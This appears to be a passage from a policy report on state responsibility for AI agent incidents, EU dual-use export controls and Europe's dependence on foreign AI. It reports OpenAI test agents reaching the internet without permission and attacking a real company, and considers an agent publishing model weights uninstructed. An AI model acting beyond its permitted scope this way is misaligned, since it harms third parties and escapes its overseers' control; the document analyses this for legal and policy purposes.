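But a state must have known about the danger, or have had good reason to know, and must have been able to act. The US government could hardly have stopped an attack between 11 and 13 July that OpenAI itself had not yet noticed. It is harder to say whether the government should have regulated such tests beforehand. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had reached the internet without permission in May, and an internal team had seen some of this. On 27 June staff looked into a security alert about the tests and decided they did not need to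 stop the run. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while". There is no public evidence that the government knew any of this.

After another such incident, a government would find it harder to claim it was unaware of the risk, because OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government body have all published accounts of AI agents attacking real targets during tests. Any state with a large AI laboratory on its territory now has reason to ask how that laboratory isolates its agents.

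Due diligence is weak because governments disagree about whether it binds them in cyberspace. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says only that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow AI agents to be developed and deployed. France and Germany are among the states that accept a binding duty, but the United States and Britain, which host several of the leading AI laboratories, have not accepted one.

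When an AI agent has no operator, due diligence is usually the only rule that still applies. The state hosting the servers would have to act once it knew about the agent, for example by ordering a cloud company to disconnect them. If the agent kept moving between countries, each host might learn of it too late and truthfully say that it had done what it reasonably could. The victim would then have no state to hold responsible, unless it could trace the agent to a government that released it or a laboratory that failed to contain it.

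### Foreseeability and intent

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that military AI makes it harder to hold individuals responsible but poses no unique difficulties for state responsibility. Marques agrees that AI leaves no "legal vacuum". A state that deploys an AI system for cyber operations is responsible for the reasonably foreseeable consequences, even if no one can reconstruct why the system acted as it did. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* extends the argument to an earlier stage, when a state may be responsible for failing to ensure that a system it develops or buys complies with international law.

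A Just Security article argues that AI agents leave a gap in responsibility, because their actions are not directly attributable to a state and responsibility usually depends on harm being foreseeable, while an agent's behaviour may be unpredictable. Companies' human rights commitments are voluntary, so a victim abroad depends largely on the domestic law of the country where the company is based.

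These positions conflict less than they appear to. Pacholska and Marques write about systems that states deploy, for which state responsibility rests mainly on Articles 4 and 7. Just Security mainly discusses agents that companies deploy, and the doubts it raises are justified for those agents.

Even when an AI system is a state's own, the UN Charter's ban on the use of force may not cover harm the state did not intend. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, reports that most commentators think a state breaches the ban only if it meant to use force, and that those who examine the point generally require that it meant to use force against the state it hit. Suppose state A sends an AI agent to spy on state B's power company, and the agent wipes the control systems. On the usual view, A has not used force, because it intended only to spy. If A meant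 to attack B's network and the agent spread to state C, A has not used force against C either.

Buchan rejects this view because it would leave victims without a remedy, and would instead ask whether a reasonable state in A's position would have foreseen the damage. Under this test, a state is responsible if its surveillance drone crashes on a village in a storm that forecasters had predicted, but not if freak weather brings the drone down. A state that deploys an agent without being reasonably confident of how it will behave is responsible for almost anything the agent does, because the uncertainty was itself foreseeable.

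Buchan's test closes the gap, but governments may not accept the consequences. Nobody can yet predict a capable agent's behaviour with much confidence, so in practice the test comes close to making states answer for every accident. Intelligence agencies would have to give up many operations or accept that a failed one might count as a use of force. The test also does not cover a company's agent, because it applies only to what states do.

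Buchan also discusses software that begins to attack although its developers never gave it that ability, which Buchan thought was not yet technically possible. The July agents came fairly close to this. OpenAI had asked them to hack, but only inside a test, and they used the same skills against a real company.

### Self-defence against an agent

Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. The International Court of Justice judges whether an act is an armed attack by its scale and effects. Stealing the answers to a test falls far short of that threshold. If an AI agent disabled air traffic control and caused crashes, that might qualify.

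The Court has also suggested that intent matters. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the United States relied partly on the damage mines had done to ships in the Persian Gulf. The judges remarked that there was no evidence Iran had aimed the mines specifically at the United States. A lawyer for the country where an agent was built could make a similar argument, since nobody aimed the agent at anyone.

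The law is also unclear on whom the victim may attack. In a 2004 advisory opinion, the Court described self-defence as a response to an armed attack by one state on another. The United States claims a wider right against non-state attackers under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. This holds that a victim may use force on another state's territory without its consent if that state will not or cannot stop the attacker. The United States relied on the doctrine in September 2014 when it began bombing Islamic State in Syria. Britain, Australia and Turkey have taken similar positions, while Mexico and Brazil have objected. Critics fear that the doctrine lets a powerful state decide for itself when it may disregard another country's borders.

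The doctrine fits AI agents poorly, although someone who accepts it for militias could extend it to an agent that the host state cannot remove. Self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. Bombing a data centre would not stop an agent that has copies elsewhere, and it would cut off every other customer. A host state that would disconnect the server if asked is neither unwilling nor unable, so the victim would have to ask first. A host may also fail to act because it does not know what the agent is doing. If ignorance counted as inability, a foreign victim in July could have claimed a right to attack servers in the United States while OpenAI was still unaware of what its agents had done.

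The plea of necessity, in Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, gives the victim state a better argument for limited action. It excuses a state for breaking an obligation when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. Unlike countermeasures, which are lawful only against a state that has broken the law, necessity does not require wrongdoing by another state. A government might invoke it to justify deleting a dangerous agent from a foreign server, but could not use it to justify armed force or anything that seriously harmed the host state's essential interests.

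### Hotlines and the odds of misattribution

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the first hotline between their capitals in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A leader who sees an attack can use it to ask the other side whether the attack is deliberate and demand that it stop. This works if whoever answers knows what their own side is doing and can order it to stop.

In July neither condition held at first. If someone had called OpenAI on 16 July to ask whether the attack was its own, an honest employee would probably have said no. A sincere but false denial may do more harm than silence, because the caller will trust the next denial less.

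Deterrence also works only if the threatened party can choose not to attack. Threats may persuade a government to supervise its laboratories more strictly, but they cannot change the behaviour of an AI agent that is already running. If the victim threatens the wrong state, that state cannot call off the attack.

Victims must often act before they know who attacked them. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* describes this problem for companies, which may have to notify regulators, insurers and clients before they can tell whether the attacker was a criminal gang, a state or a laboratory running a test. A government deciding whether to retaliate faces the same problem with more at stake.

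Some invented numbers show how AI could make the problem worse. Suppose analysts begin by thinking it four times as likely that a rival state is behind an attack as that anyone else is. They then learn that the operation was long, skilful and well coordinated. If that evidence is five times as likely when the rival is responsible as when someone else is, they multiply the odds:

4 × 5 = 20, or odds of 20 to 1, which is a probability of 20 ÷ 21 ≈ 95%

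If leaders require 90% before they retaliate, they would go ahead. Now suppose that AI lets criminals, or a company's badly contained test, produce an operation of the same quality. The evidence is then only 1.2 times as likely if the rival is responsible:

4 × 1.2 = 4.8, or odds of 4.8 to 1, which is a probability of 4.8 ÷ 5.8 ≈ 83%

This falls short of the 90% threshold, although nothing about the attack itself has changed. To reach it, the evidence would have to be at least 2.25 times as likely if the rival were guilty as if it were not. The starting odds would probably fall too, since more actors could now be responsible. If they fell to 2 to 1, the probability that the rival is guilty would be 71%.

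Tracing an attack to its source does not show whether a government ordered it. If analysts are 95% sure that an attack came from a rival's laboratory, and think there is an 80% chance that the government ordered any attack from there, the probability of a deliberate state attack is 76%. Investigators who correctly traced the July intrusion to an American company could still have badly misjudged the motive.

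Lower confidence that a state is responsible makes mistaken retaliation less likely, as long as leaders don't lower the confidence they require before retaliating. But it also helps a guilty state, which can blame a runaway AI agent and expect some people to believe the claim. Leaders might respond by lowering their threshold to keep their threats credible. If they retaliated at 83% confidence, they would be wrong about one time in six, compared with about one in twenty at 95%.

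AI can also help investigators. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would normally have taken days. It used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the attack data. The analysis reconstructed the intruder's actions but did not identify who was running it. OpenAI made that connection from activity on its own network. Better forensics may therefore do little to prevent misattribution unless AI companies also check their own records quickly and share what they find.

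### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have several ways to talk in a crisis, but none was designed for an AI system acting without instructions. Their defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the US defence secretary. A separate hotline, agreed in 2015, was for problems with requests for help in cybercrime investigations.

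US and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither step created a duty to report an AI incident. As of early December 2026, neither government seemed to have publicly confirmed that a dedicated notification channel for such incidents was working.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident may be a better model than a leaders' hotline. Governments adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and both the United States and China are parties. If an accident may spread significant radiation across a border, the state where it happened must promptly tell the countries at risk what occurred, when and where. The duty covers both public and private facilities, regardless of fault.

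A similar rule for AI would have let the US government warn other countries on 20 July that the agents were American, that no official had directed them and that OpenAI was containing them. The warning would be most useful in the first hours, before a victim had decided whom to blame. The receiving state would still have to decide whether to believe it, since a government that had ordered the attack might send the same message. Technical records from the company would make the warning more credible, but they would also reveal what an unreleased model can do. Coe and Vaynman describe the same conflict between openness and security in arms inspections.

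A notice of this kind also depends on somebody recognising the agent as theirs. If the agent had no operator, the first warning would probably come from a victim. The most useful recipient would be an official in the host country who could, at any hour, get a cloud company to disconnect servers and preserve records, and a telephone line between defence ministries does not reach that official directly.

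## How the European Union's dual-use export controls work

A company in the European Union that wants to export a dual-use item follows EU rules but applies to its own government for the licence. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2021), known as the Dual-Use Regulation, contains these rules and has applied directly in every member state since September 2021. Its common control list, Annex I, contains more than 1,800 items. Exporting any of them from the EU requires a licence, called an authorisation in the Regulation.

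### Who decides what

Dual-use export controls involve both trade policy, which belongs to the EU, and national security, which under the EU treaty "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". In 1995 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of Fritz Werner, a German company that wanted to sell a furnace to Libya. The Court held that an export restriction is still trade policy when its purpose is security. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) cites this ruling as a basis for common rules.

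Governments nevertheless kept the power to decide on individual sales. Those decisions often depend on secret intelligence and on relations with the buyer's country, and the Commission has no spy agency or army of its own.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| What goes on the common list | The Commission, following commitments that member states have accepted; the Parliament or the Council can object within two months |
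| Whether to grant a licence | The authority of the country where the exporter is based |
| Whether to require a licence for an unlisted item | Usually the same national authority |
| Whether to have a national list | Each member state |
| How to punish violations | Each member state |

A licence from one country is valid throughout the EU, so governments rely on each other's judgement. Suppose a Danish company wants to sell a listed machine to a buyer in India, and the machine is stored in Poland. Denmark decides on the licence, but it must consult Poland and is bound by any objection Poland makes within ten working days. If the machine is in Denmark and Poland has refused a similar sale to the same buyer, Denmark must still consult Poland but can approve the sale if it explains why. EU countries can therefore undercut each other's refusals, as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can.

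The Dual-Use Coordination Group tries to keep national practice consistent. A Commission official chairs it, and each member state sends a representative. The group can examine any question about how the Regulation applies, but it cannot grant or refuse a licence. According to the European Commission's *On the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026), the group met eight times in 2024 and discussed subjects including intangible transfers and the definition of "exporter". A body for enforcement agencies, under the group, met six times.

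### Licences for items that are not on the list

Article 4 of the Regulation is the general catch-all control. It requires a licence for an unlisted item if the national authority tells the exporter that the item may be intended for one of three uses:

- nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles that can carry them;
- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo from the EU, the UN or the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe;
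- parts for military goods that someone exported from the EU illegally.

An exporter who knows of such a use must report it, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion. A firm would have such grounds if it received an order for unlisted electric motors from a trading company with no website and an address beside a missile factory, even if it did not know where the motors would go. *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026), a Commission notice from May in the Official Journal of the European Union, records that 15 states and part of Belgium have adopted this stricter rule. Germany, France and the Netherlands have not.

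Article 5 covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items, which are products specially designed for covertly watching people through their data and communications. An exporter needs a licence if the authority warns that the item may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. Armed groups can also commit such violations, so the article could apply to a sale to a militia as well as to a police force. Exporters must report any such misuse that their own checks on a customer reveal. Nine member states and part of Belgium also require a licence when the exporter has grounds to suspect such misuse.

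If all member states agree that a particular kind of surveillance sale needs a licence, the European Commission publishes that decision for exporters across the EU. This is one of the few ways the EU can create a control without an international regime. In January 2024 the Commission described it as untested.

Article 9 allows a member state to control or ban exports of other unlisted items for reasons of human rights or public security, "including the prevention of acts of terrorism". The Official Journal of the European Union lists 19 of the 27 states as having such measures, but their entries differ widely. Germany has a detailed list that includes quantum computers and certain radio base stations going to Sudan or South Sudan. The entries for Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Denmark only describe a power to impose controls by government order.

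Article 10 lets member states use another member state's national control list if the Commission has published it in a compilation. Lester (2026), in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, names only Spain, the Netherlands and Finland as contributors to the July 2026 edition. Finland's list covers powerful chips such as GPUs, which most AI developers use. Under Article 10, an exporter in Portugal needs a licence for an item on Finland's list only if the Portuguese authority has told the exporter that the particular goods may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights.

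### What the 2024 figures can show

Member states authorised dual-use trade worth €77.6 billion in 2024, about 3% of the EU's goods exports to the rest of the world, according to the European Commission's implementation report. They refused 487 transactions worth €0.2 billion.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Value authorised | €71 billion | €77.6 billion |
| Infringements reported | 192 | 270 |
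| Penalties and fines | 122 | 144 |
| Cyber-surveillance licences granted | 330 | 293 |
| Cyber-surveillance licences refused | 20 | 13 |

The report counts 133,470 authorisations and notifications for 2024. Officials examined fewer sales than that, because about 85% were uses of general authorisations, which any exporter may use after meeting set conditions and notifying the authority. Nearly all uses of the EU-wide general authorisations were for exports to ten close partners, including the United States, Britain and Japan. Officials issued 18,549 individual licences, each for one exporter and one end user or consignee.

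The choice of total changes the refusal rate a great deal. Measured against all 133,470 entries, 487 refusals come to less than 0.4%. If they all concerned individual licences, the rate would be:

487 ÷ (18,549 + 487) ≈ 2.6%

Neither figure shows whether the controls work. A low refusal rate could mean that officials are lenient, or that exporters know the rules and do not apply for sales they expect the authority to refuse. The rate also leaves out smugglers, who do not apply for licences.

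Infringements rose by about 41%, which likewise may mean that companies broke the rules more often or that investigators became better at catching them. Extra inspectors probably do not explain the increase, because the number of staff administering the controls was stable at 415 full-time posts. The authorities carried out 1,353 compliance audits, but the report does not estimate how many violations they missed.

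The trade data also has gaps. Global licences, which let one exporter sell repeatedly to several buyers or countries, account for 47% of the authorised value. They often contain estimated or open-ended amounts, and the Commission does not break down their value by destination. Among individual licences, China was the largest destination by value, at €9.6 billion. That is the value of the exports authorised, and exporters may have shipped less.

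Authorities received 320 applications for cyber-surveillance exports, covering 71 destinations. Most concerned systems for intercepting telecommunications, and 18 concerned intrusion software. Refusals fell from 5.7% of decisions in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024. The report does not include who the buyers were or what they did with the equipment, so an outsider cannot judge from it whether 293 approvals were too many.

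### How the EU acts when Wassenaar stalls

In its January 2024 White Paper, the European Commission wrote that the EU could not adopt uniform controls independently of the international regimes "except in very limited areas". It proposed four remedies: adding items whose adoption had stalled at Wassenaar to the common list, creating a senior political forum on export controls, coordinating national lists before governments adopted them, and evaluating the Regulation early.

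The Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment were the best-known national measures. From September 2023 the Netherlands required licences for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, which print fine circuit patterns by shining ultraviolet light through a film of water. A year later it extended the requirement to older models. By July 2026 the Dutch list also covered equipment for depositing, etching and measuring the layers of a chip, along with related software and technology, according to Lester.

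The Regulation only partly closes the gap that national lists leave in the single market. Suppose a Dutch factory sells a used machine to a dealer in Portugal, which has no national measures under Article 9. The Netherlands could require a licence for the transfer, but only if the seller or the authority already knows that the machine will leave the EU. Once the machine is in Portugal, the dealer can export it to China without a licence unless Portuguese officials issue a warning. If the dealer doesn't mention the buyer until the machine arrives, the two governments may not find out in time.

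An entry on the EU's common control list closes this route. The latest entries are in the 2026 update, Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, which the Commission announced on 14 September and which is now in force, according to AEB.

Entry 3A501 now covers more integrated circuits, including some advanced computing chips. Entry 3B501 adds equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, for depositing the metals molybdenum and ruthenium, and for cleaning single wafers. Of the three national lists in the July compilation, only Finland's had covered AI chips. Few factories in Europe make such chips, so the chip controls will probably matter most when companies resell them or ship servers containing them onward.

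These entries rest on commitments that EU members made without Wassenaar's full agreement, so their legal basis is open to challenge. An exporter who lost a sale could argue in court that the Commission was using a power it said in 2024 that it lacked. The Commission could reply that the Regulation refers to commitments that member states "have accepted as members of" the regimes, and does not require every member of a regime to accept them. That reading is reasonable, but no court seems to have ruled on it.

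This method also depends on unanimity within the EU. If one government had refused to make the same promise as the others in 2025, the Commission would have had a much weaker case for a common entry. A single member state can probably still block an EU control, although Russia can no longer do so by itself.

Oversight of the Commission's power to change the list has been fairly light. The Parliament and the Council had until June 2026 to oppose renewing the power for another five years. The Commission was supposed to report by December 2025 on how it had used the power, but its report, *On the delegation of power to adopt delegated acts* (2026), is dated 24 July 2026, after the deadline for opposing the renewal. The Parliament and the Council can still object to each new list within two months.

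The other proposals have progressed less. In April 2025 the Commission recommended ways for governments to coordinate their national lists, but each step is voluntary, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes its recommendation on coordination of national export control lists*. On the political forum, CSIS reported that the Council proposed regular meetings on important export control questions.

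Common entries do not end pressure from Washington either. In late November 2026, a US bill proposed new restrictions that could affect ASML. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, called the EU's controls "effective" and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). The 2024 data cannot establish that there was no leakage, because they count only the violations that authorities found.

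### An armed group downloads a European model

Suppose a start-up in Nantes posts the weights of a general-purpose AI model on a public website. An armed group in a country under an EU arms embargo downloads them and uses the model to help its drones recognise vehicles. Most of the parties are quite easy to identify under the Regulation.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who is the exporter? | The start-up, because it decided to make the file available |
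| What is the item? | Software or technology that is not on the common list |
| What is the destination? | Every country outside the EU where people can download the file |
| Which authority is responsible? | The French licensing authority |
| Who is the end user? | Nobody knows at the time of release |

Under Article 2, "export" includes making software or technology available in electronic form to people outside the EU. The start-up therefore exports the weights when it opens the download page, even though it has never dealt with the armed group that receives them.

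An export needs a licence only if one of the Regulation's controls applies. The common list does not cover the weights, and even if it did, the public-domain exemption would probably exempt their publication. A licence could therefore be required only under the rules for unlisted items.

Article 4 might cover the drones, because "military end-use" includes building an item into military equipment. It would not cover a group that used the same model to plan an ambush or write ransom notes. The article also refers to an embargo on a country, but some embargoes, such as the UN's in Yemen, target an armed group, and officials would have to decide whether such an embargo meets the article's requirement.

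Even for the drones, the start-up would have needed a licence only if the French authority had warned it before the release or if it had known of the group's plan. France has not adopted the stricter rule, under which suspicion is enough. A company in Italy or Sweden would face that rule, but general awareness that criminals use the internet probably would not trigger it, because otherwise every open release would need a licence.

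Article 5 does not apply because the start-up did not design the model for covert surveillance. Article 9 fits the danger best because it mentions terrorism. France could use it to require a licence for publishing certain weights, but an individual licence covers only one end user or consignee, and the applicant must name the end user, the country of destination and the intended use. The start-up could not name them for a file that is open to everyone. Officials would have to approve or block the release as a whole, which would affect universities and hospitals as much as armed groups.

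The controls therefore fail before the release, because the authority has no customer to check, and again afterwards, because withdrawing permission does not delete the group's copy. The Regulation also does not cover the transfer if the group passes the weights to an ally in another non-EU country.

If French intelligence learned of the group's plan a week before publication, the authority could tell the start-up under Article 4 that it needs a licence, then refuse to grant one. France would normally have to give the other member states the relevant information. But the start-up could already have shared the weights with a partner in Germany, since a transfer inside the EU usually needs no licence. German officials would then have to warn the partner as well.

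The rules work much better when the start-up sends the weights to a named customer. The start-up can check the customer and report what it knows, and the authority can compare the name with its intelligence. If the start-up's engineers help the customer, the EU-wide rule on technical assistance applies only when the help concerns items on the common list. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, only six states and part of Belgium have extended that rule to unlisted items. France has not, although an arms embargo might still forbid the help.

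An AI agent could also publish the weights without being told to. The Regulation defines the exporter of an electronic file as the person or company that "decides to transmit" it or make it available. If the start-up's agent uploaded the file while carrying out another task, the company could argue that nobody had decided to export anything. The French authority might answer that the company chose to give the agent access to the weights and the internet. The authority's argument seems stronger, since a company could otherwise escape the rules by supervising its software badly. But the definition does not settle the point, and any penalty would depend on French law.

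### The evaluation that opened in 2026

The Commission launched an overall evaluation of the Regulation in June 2026, as it announced in *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). The White Paper had called for an early evaluation, and the launch came about eleven weeks before the Regulation's two-year window for it opened on 10 September.

The evaluation examines whether the controls have helped to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction and to protect human rights. *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, says it also covers burdens on legitimate trade, fair competition between exporters, innovation and international research. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published a summary of the replies, so the clearest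 guide to what companies want is their response to the White Paper in 2024.

Industry groups complained most often about differences between national rules. AmCham EU's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024), a position paper from American companies in Europe, argued that conflicting rules were hardest on small firms and universities, which have fewer people to deal with them. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, wanted coordination to remove the problems caused by separate national lists.

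Industry groups disagreed about how far the EU should move away from Wassenaar. CSIS reported that VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 engineering companies, wanted Wassenaar's members to put proposed controls into effect even if Russia vetoed them. Two Swedish industry associations preferred a separate EU regime. DigitalEurope, a technology lobby, asked for expert groups on individual technologies and for coordination with the United States to avoid unilateral restrictions.

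The European Parliament has pressed for more uniform controls. In June 2023, after an inquiry into the Pegasus spyware, it also called for stronger controls on exports of cyber-surveillance items.

The 2025 and 2026 lists have largely met VDMA's demand within the EU. They have helped small exporters less, because these firms still face different national rules on suspicion, technical assistance and unlisted goods. A single set of rules would help small exporters, but governments would have to give up some of their discretion over security. Governments seem reluctant to do so, given that the 2025 recommendation was voluntary.

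These demands mostly concern sales to identifiable customers. To deal with the model from Nantes, lawmakers would also have to decide whether publishing a dangerous file should ever need permission, and who counts as the exporter when software acts without instructions. The Commission has until September 2028 to report its findings, and the Parliament and the Council would then have to agree to any change to the Regulation's articles.

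## European strategic autonomy and dependence on foreign AI

The EU's export rules cover what leaves Europe, so they were no help when an American order cut European users off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. European governments discuss this kind of problem as a question of strategic autonomy, an idea that began in defence policy.

### From defence policy to technology

Tony Blair and Jacques Chirac set out the idea of European strategic autonomy at Saint-Malo in December 1998. Europe had relied on American air power and diplomacy to end the war in Bosnia, and the two leaders declared that the Union must have "the capacity for autonomous action, backed up by credible military forces". EU leaders used the term itself in December 2013, in conclusions about the defence industry, and the EU's Global Strategy of 2016 made it a general aim of foreign policy. That November, ministers described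 it as acting alone "when and where necessary and with partners wherever possible". The reference to partners mattered to members such as Poland, which relied on NATO and did not want to alienate the United States.

During the pandemic Europe ran short of masks and then of chips, and the idea of strategic autonomy spread to trade and industry. In October 2020 EU leaders made strategic autonomy "while preserving an open economy" a key objective of the Union. In its Economic Security Strategy of June 2023, the Commission listed economic dependence as one of the main risks to Europe, because other states could use it as a weapon. Four months later it named AI, advanced chips, quantum technology and biotechnology as the four technologies whose risks governments should assess first. Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, has since linked the military and industrial sides of strategic autonomy,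 quoting Jacques Delors to the effect that defence depends on technology and technology on industry (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

In military terms, European strategic autonomy meant being able to run an operation without the United States. A practical test of autonomy in AI is how long a hospital, a bank or a defence ministry could keep working after a foreign supplier, or that supplier's government, cut off access.

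### How dependent Europe is

The most quoted figure is that the EU relies on other countries for over 80% of its digital technology. According to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, the EU applies this figure to "key digital products, services, infrastructure, and intellectual property". Because it combines things as different as phones and patents, it is a poor measure of the EU's dependence on foreign AI.

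According to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, the European Commission and the European Parliament estimate that 70% of the EU's cloud computing comes from outside the bloc. In 2025, the market researcher Synergy Research Group likewise found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of the European cloud market and European providers about 15%.

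Nolan cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026), the EU wants to triple Europe's share to 15% by 2030, which implies about 5% today. These shares are approximate. In 2025 Epoch thought its data on large computing clusters covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity.

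Europe is weakest in the models themselves. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and 3 from Europe. France's Mistral is the EU's leading developer, but its models trail the best American ones.

Estimates of Europe's dependence on foreign arms vary heavily with what is counted. SIPRI found that the United States supplied 64% of the arms that European NATO members imported in 2020–24, but import figures exclude what countries buy from their own manufacturers. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London found that, in purchases from February 2022 to September 2024, at least 52% of the money went to European systems and 34% to American ones. Neither institute measured the software inside the weapons, and there seems to be no reliable figure for the foreign share of Europe's military AI.

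### How Europeans reacted to the June order

The Commission responded cautiously at first. Its spokesperson for technological sovereignty, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. The Commission had a direct interest in the matter. The German Marshall Fund reports that early that month the EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

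Finnish MEP Aura Salla said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight. German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The French AI and Digital Council argued in *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, that governments were coming to treat such cut-offs as normal. It called for European frontier research and for enough computing power that American companies would not take it all. It also feared that talk of existential risk would give governments an excuse to lock down advanced models and restrict open ones.

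In July the European Commission published a fuller response, its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commission complained that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often decide who gets the strongest models. It promised a blueprint by the end of 2026 with criteria for giving European organisations access, and contingency measures in case a company or foreign government withdraws that access. The blueprint will not bind AI companies. The Commission also plans to explore buying access jointly with member states.

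Many companies carried on much as before. Thales and Telefónica had signed cloud partnerships with Google in May, and Raconteur found little sign that European firms would stop buying American technology. SAP wrote in June that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable". Other companies spread their risk across several suppliers. Siemens uses American and European models as well as China's DeepSeek and Qwen, and Renault combines models from Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek. Intelligence agencies have been more willing to switch suppliers. France's domestic intelligence service said in June that it was replacing the American data company Palantir with a French firm, ChapsVision, and its German counterpart has also changed supplier.

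The companies' choice is defensible because Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, and a manufacturer that gave up the best tools for years to avoid such an interruption would probably lose more than it gained. An intelligence service, however, has to plan for a longer and more hostile cut-off.

### Build, buy, download or bargain

Some researchers want Europe to build its own frontier models. In a Science Media Center interview summarised by The Decoder, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin said that American models can be shut off at any time, sometimes for opaque reasons. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", after the aircraft maker that European governments created to compete with Boeing. The best argument for building them is that no other remedy gives Europe the newest capabilities, such as those of Mythos 5, on its own terms.

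The obstacles are mostly physical and financial. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen pointed out that Europe lacks large data centres and that German power generation has fallen to its 1985 level. Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, add slow grid connections, scarce capital and salaries too low to keep the best engineers. Sandra Wachter of Oxford questions the need to race, arguing that if European models are only a few percentage points worse, smaller and more efficient ones may serve most users at far lower cost.

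Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete with models like Mythos and should secure access to them through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. In *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open*, Ballesteros and Lundblad (2026) suggest that such contracts could guarantee continued access, the right to move data elsewhere and fallback access to essential assets, and impose penalties if the service stops.

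Such terms would help if a company raised its prices or dropped a product. They would have helped little in June, because no contract can require an American company to break American export law. A hospital might receive some compensation under a penalty clause, but it would not get the model back. The most useful fallback would be a copy of the weights on a European server, but few developers would agree to that because the copy could be stolen. Ballesteros and Lundblad themselves note that being a large customer helps Europe less when a government acts on security grounds.

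Open-weight models solve this problem because nobody can recall a copy already downloaded to a European server. At the prices given earlier, a company can run even a very large model for about $17,500 a month. A European bank could keep one ready as a reserve while using an American service every day. Most of the best open models are Chinese, which brings risks of hidden flaws and political embarrassment, but a Chinese ministry cannot switch off a downloaded copy either. The weakness is future supply, since a reserve model would gradually fall behind without new releases to replace it. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing weights, and China's draft rules of October would give Beijing a way to slow new releases.

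The remaining proposal is to use what others need from Europe, above all ASML's lithography machines, as leverage. Ballesteros and Lundblad want Europe to have enough leverage to make dependence mutual, and point out that the United States relies on Dutch lithography and European business software. Sevenard and Cook doubt this would work, because retaliating would hurt Europe more than its target.

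Their doubt seems justified for a sudden cut-off. Refusing to sell a lithography machine affects chip production months or years later, while Fable 5 disappeared within hours. Some of ASML's light sources come from its factory in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate against the company directly. The EU also has an Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, which lets it restrict trade with a country that tries to force a change in European policy. But the June order did not demand any such change, so the instrument probably would not have applied. The Commission can also take four months to examine a case, and the order lasted 18 days. Lithography is more useful in slow negotiations, where the United States wants Dutch cooperation for years ahead and Europe could ask for reliable access to models in return.

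For most civilian users, keeping an open model in reserve is the cheapest protection available now. It does not replace a frontier model for the few tasks that need one, such as finding software flaws before attackers do.

### What governments have funded

European leaders have announced very large sums, but most are targets for investment that others would have to make.

| Plan | Sum | Source of the money |
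|---|---|---|
| Technological Sovereignty Package (June 2026) | €422 billion over about ten years | Mostly a target for public and private investment |
| Seven AI gigafactories | About €30 billion | €10 billion from the EU; most of the rest still to be raised |
| European Future AI Initiative (December 2026) | More than €1 billion, plus computing time | €800 million from private partners over five years |
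| Projects from 80 companies (December 2026) | More than €3 billion | The companies and their partners |

The package came out on 3 June, nine days before the order. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) breaks the total into €120 billion for chips, €200 billion for data centres, €100 billion for cloud services, AI and gigafactories, and €2 billion for open-source software. Nolan reports that the Commission had not yet confirmed how it would finance the package, and that only about 10% of public cloud contracts would include a strong European sovereignty standard. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble".

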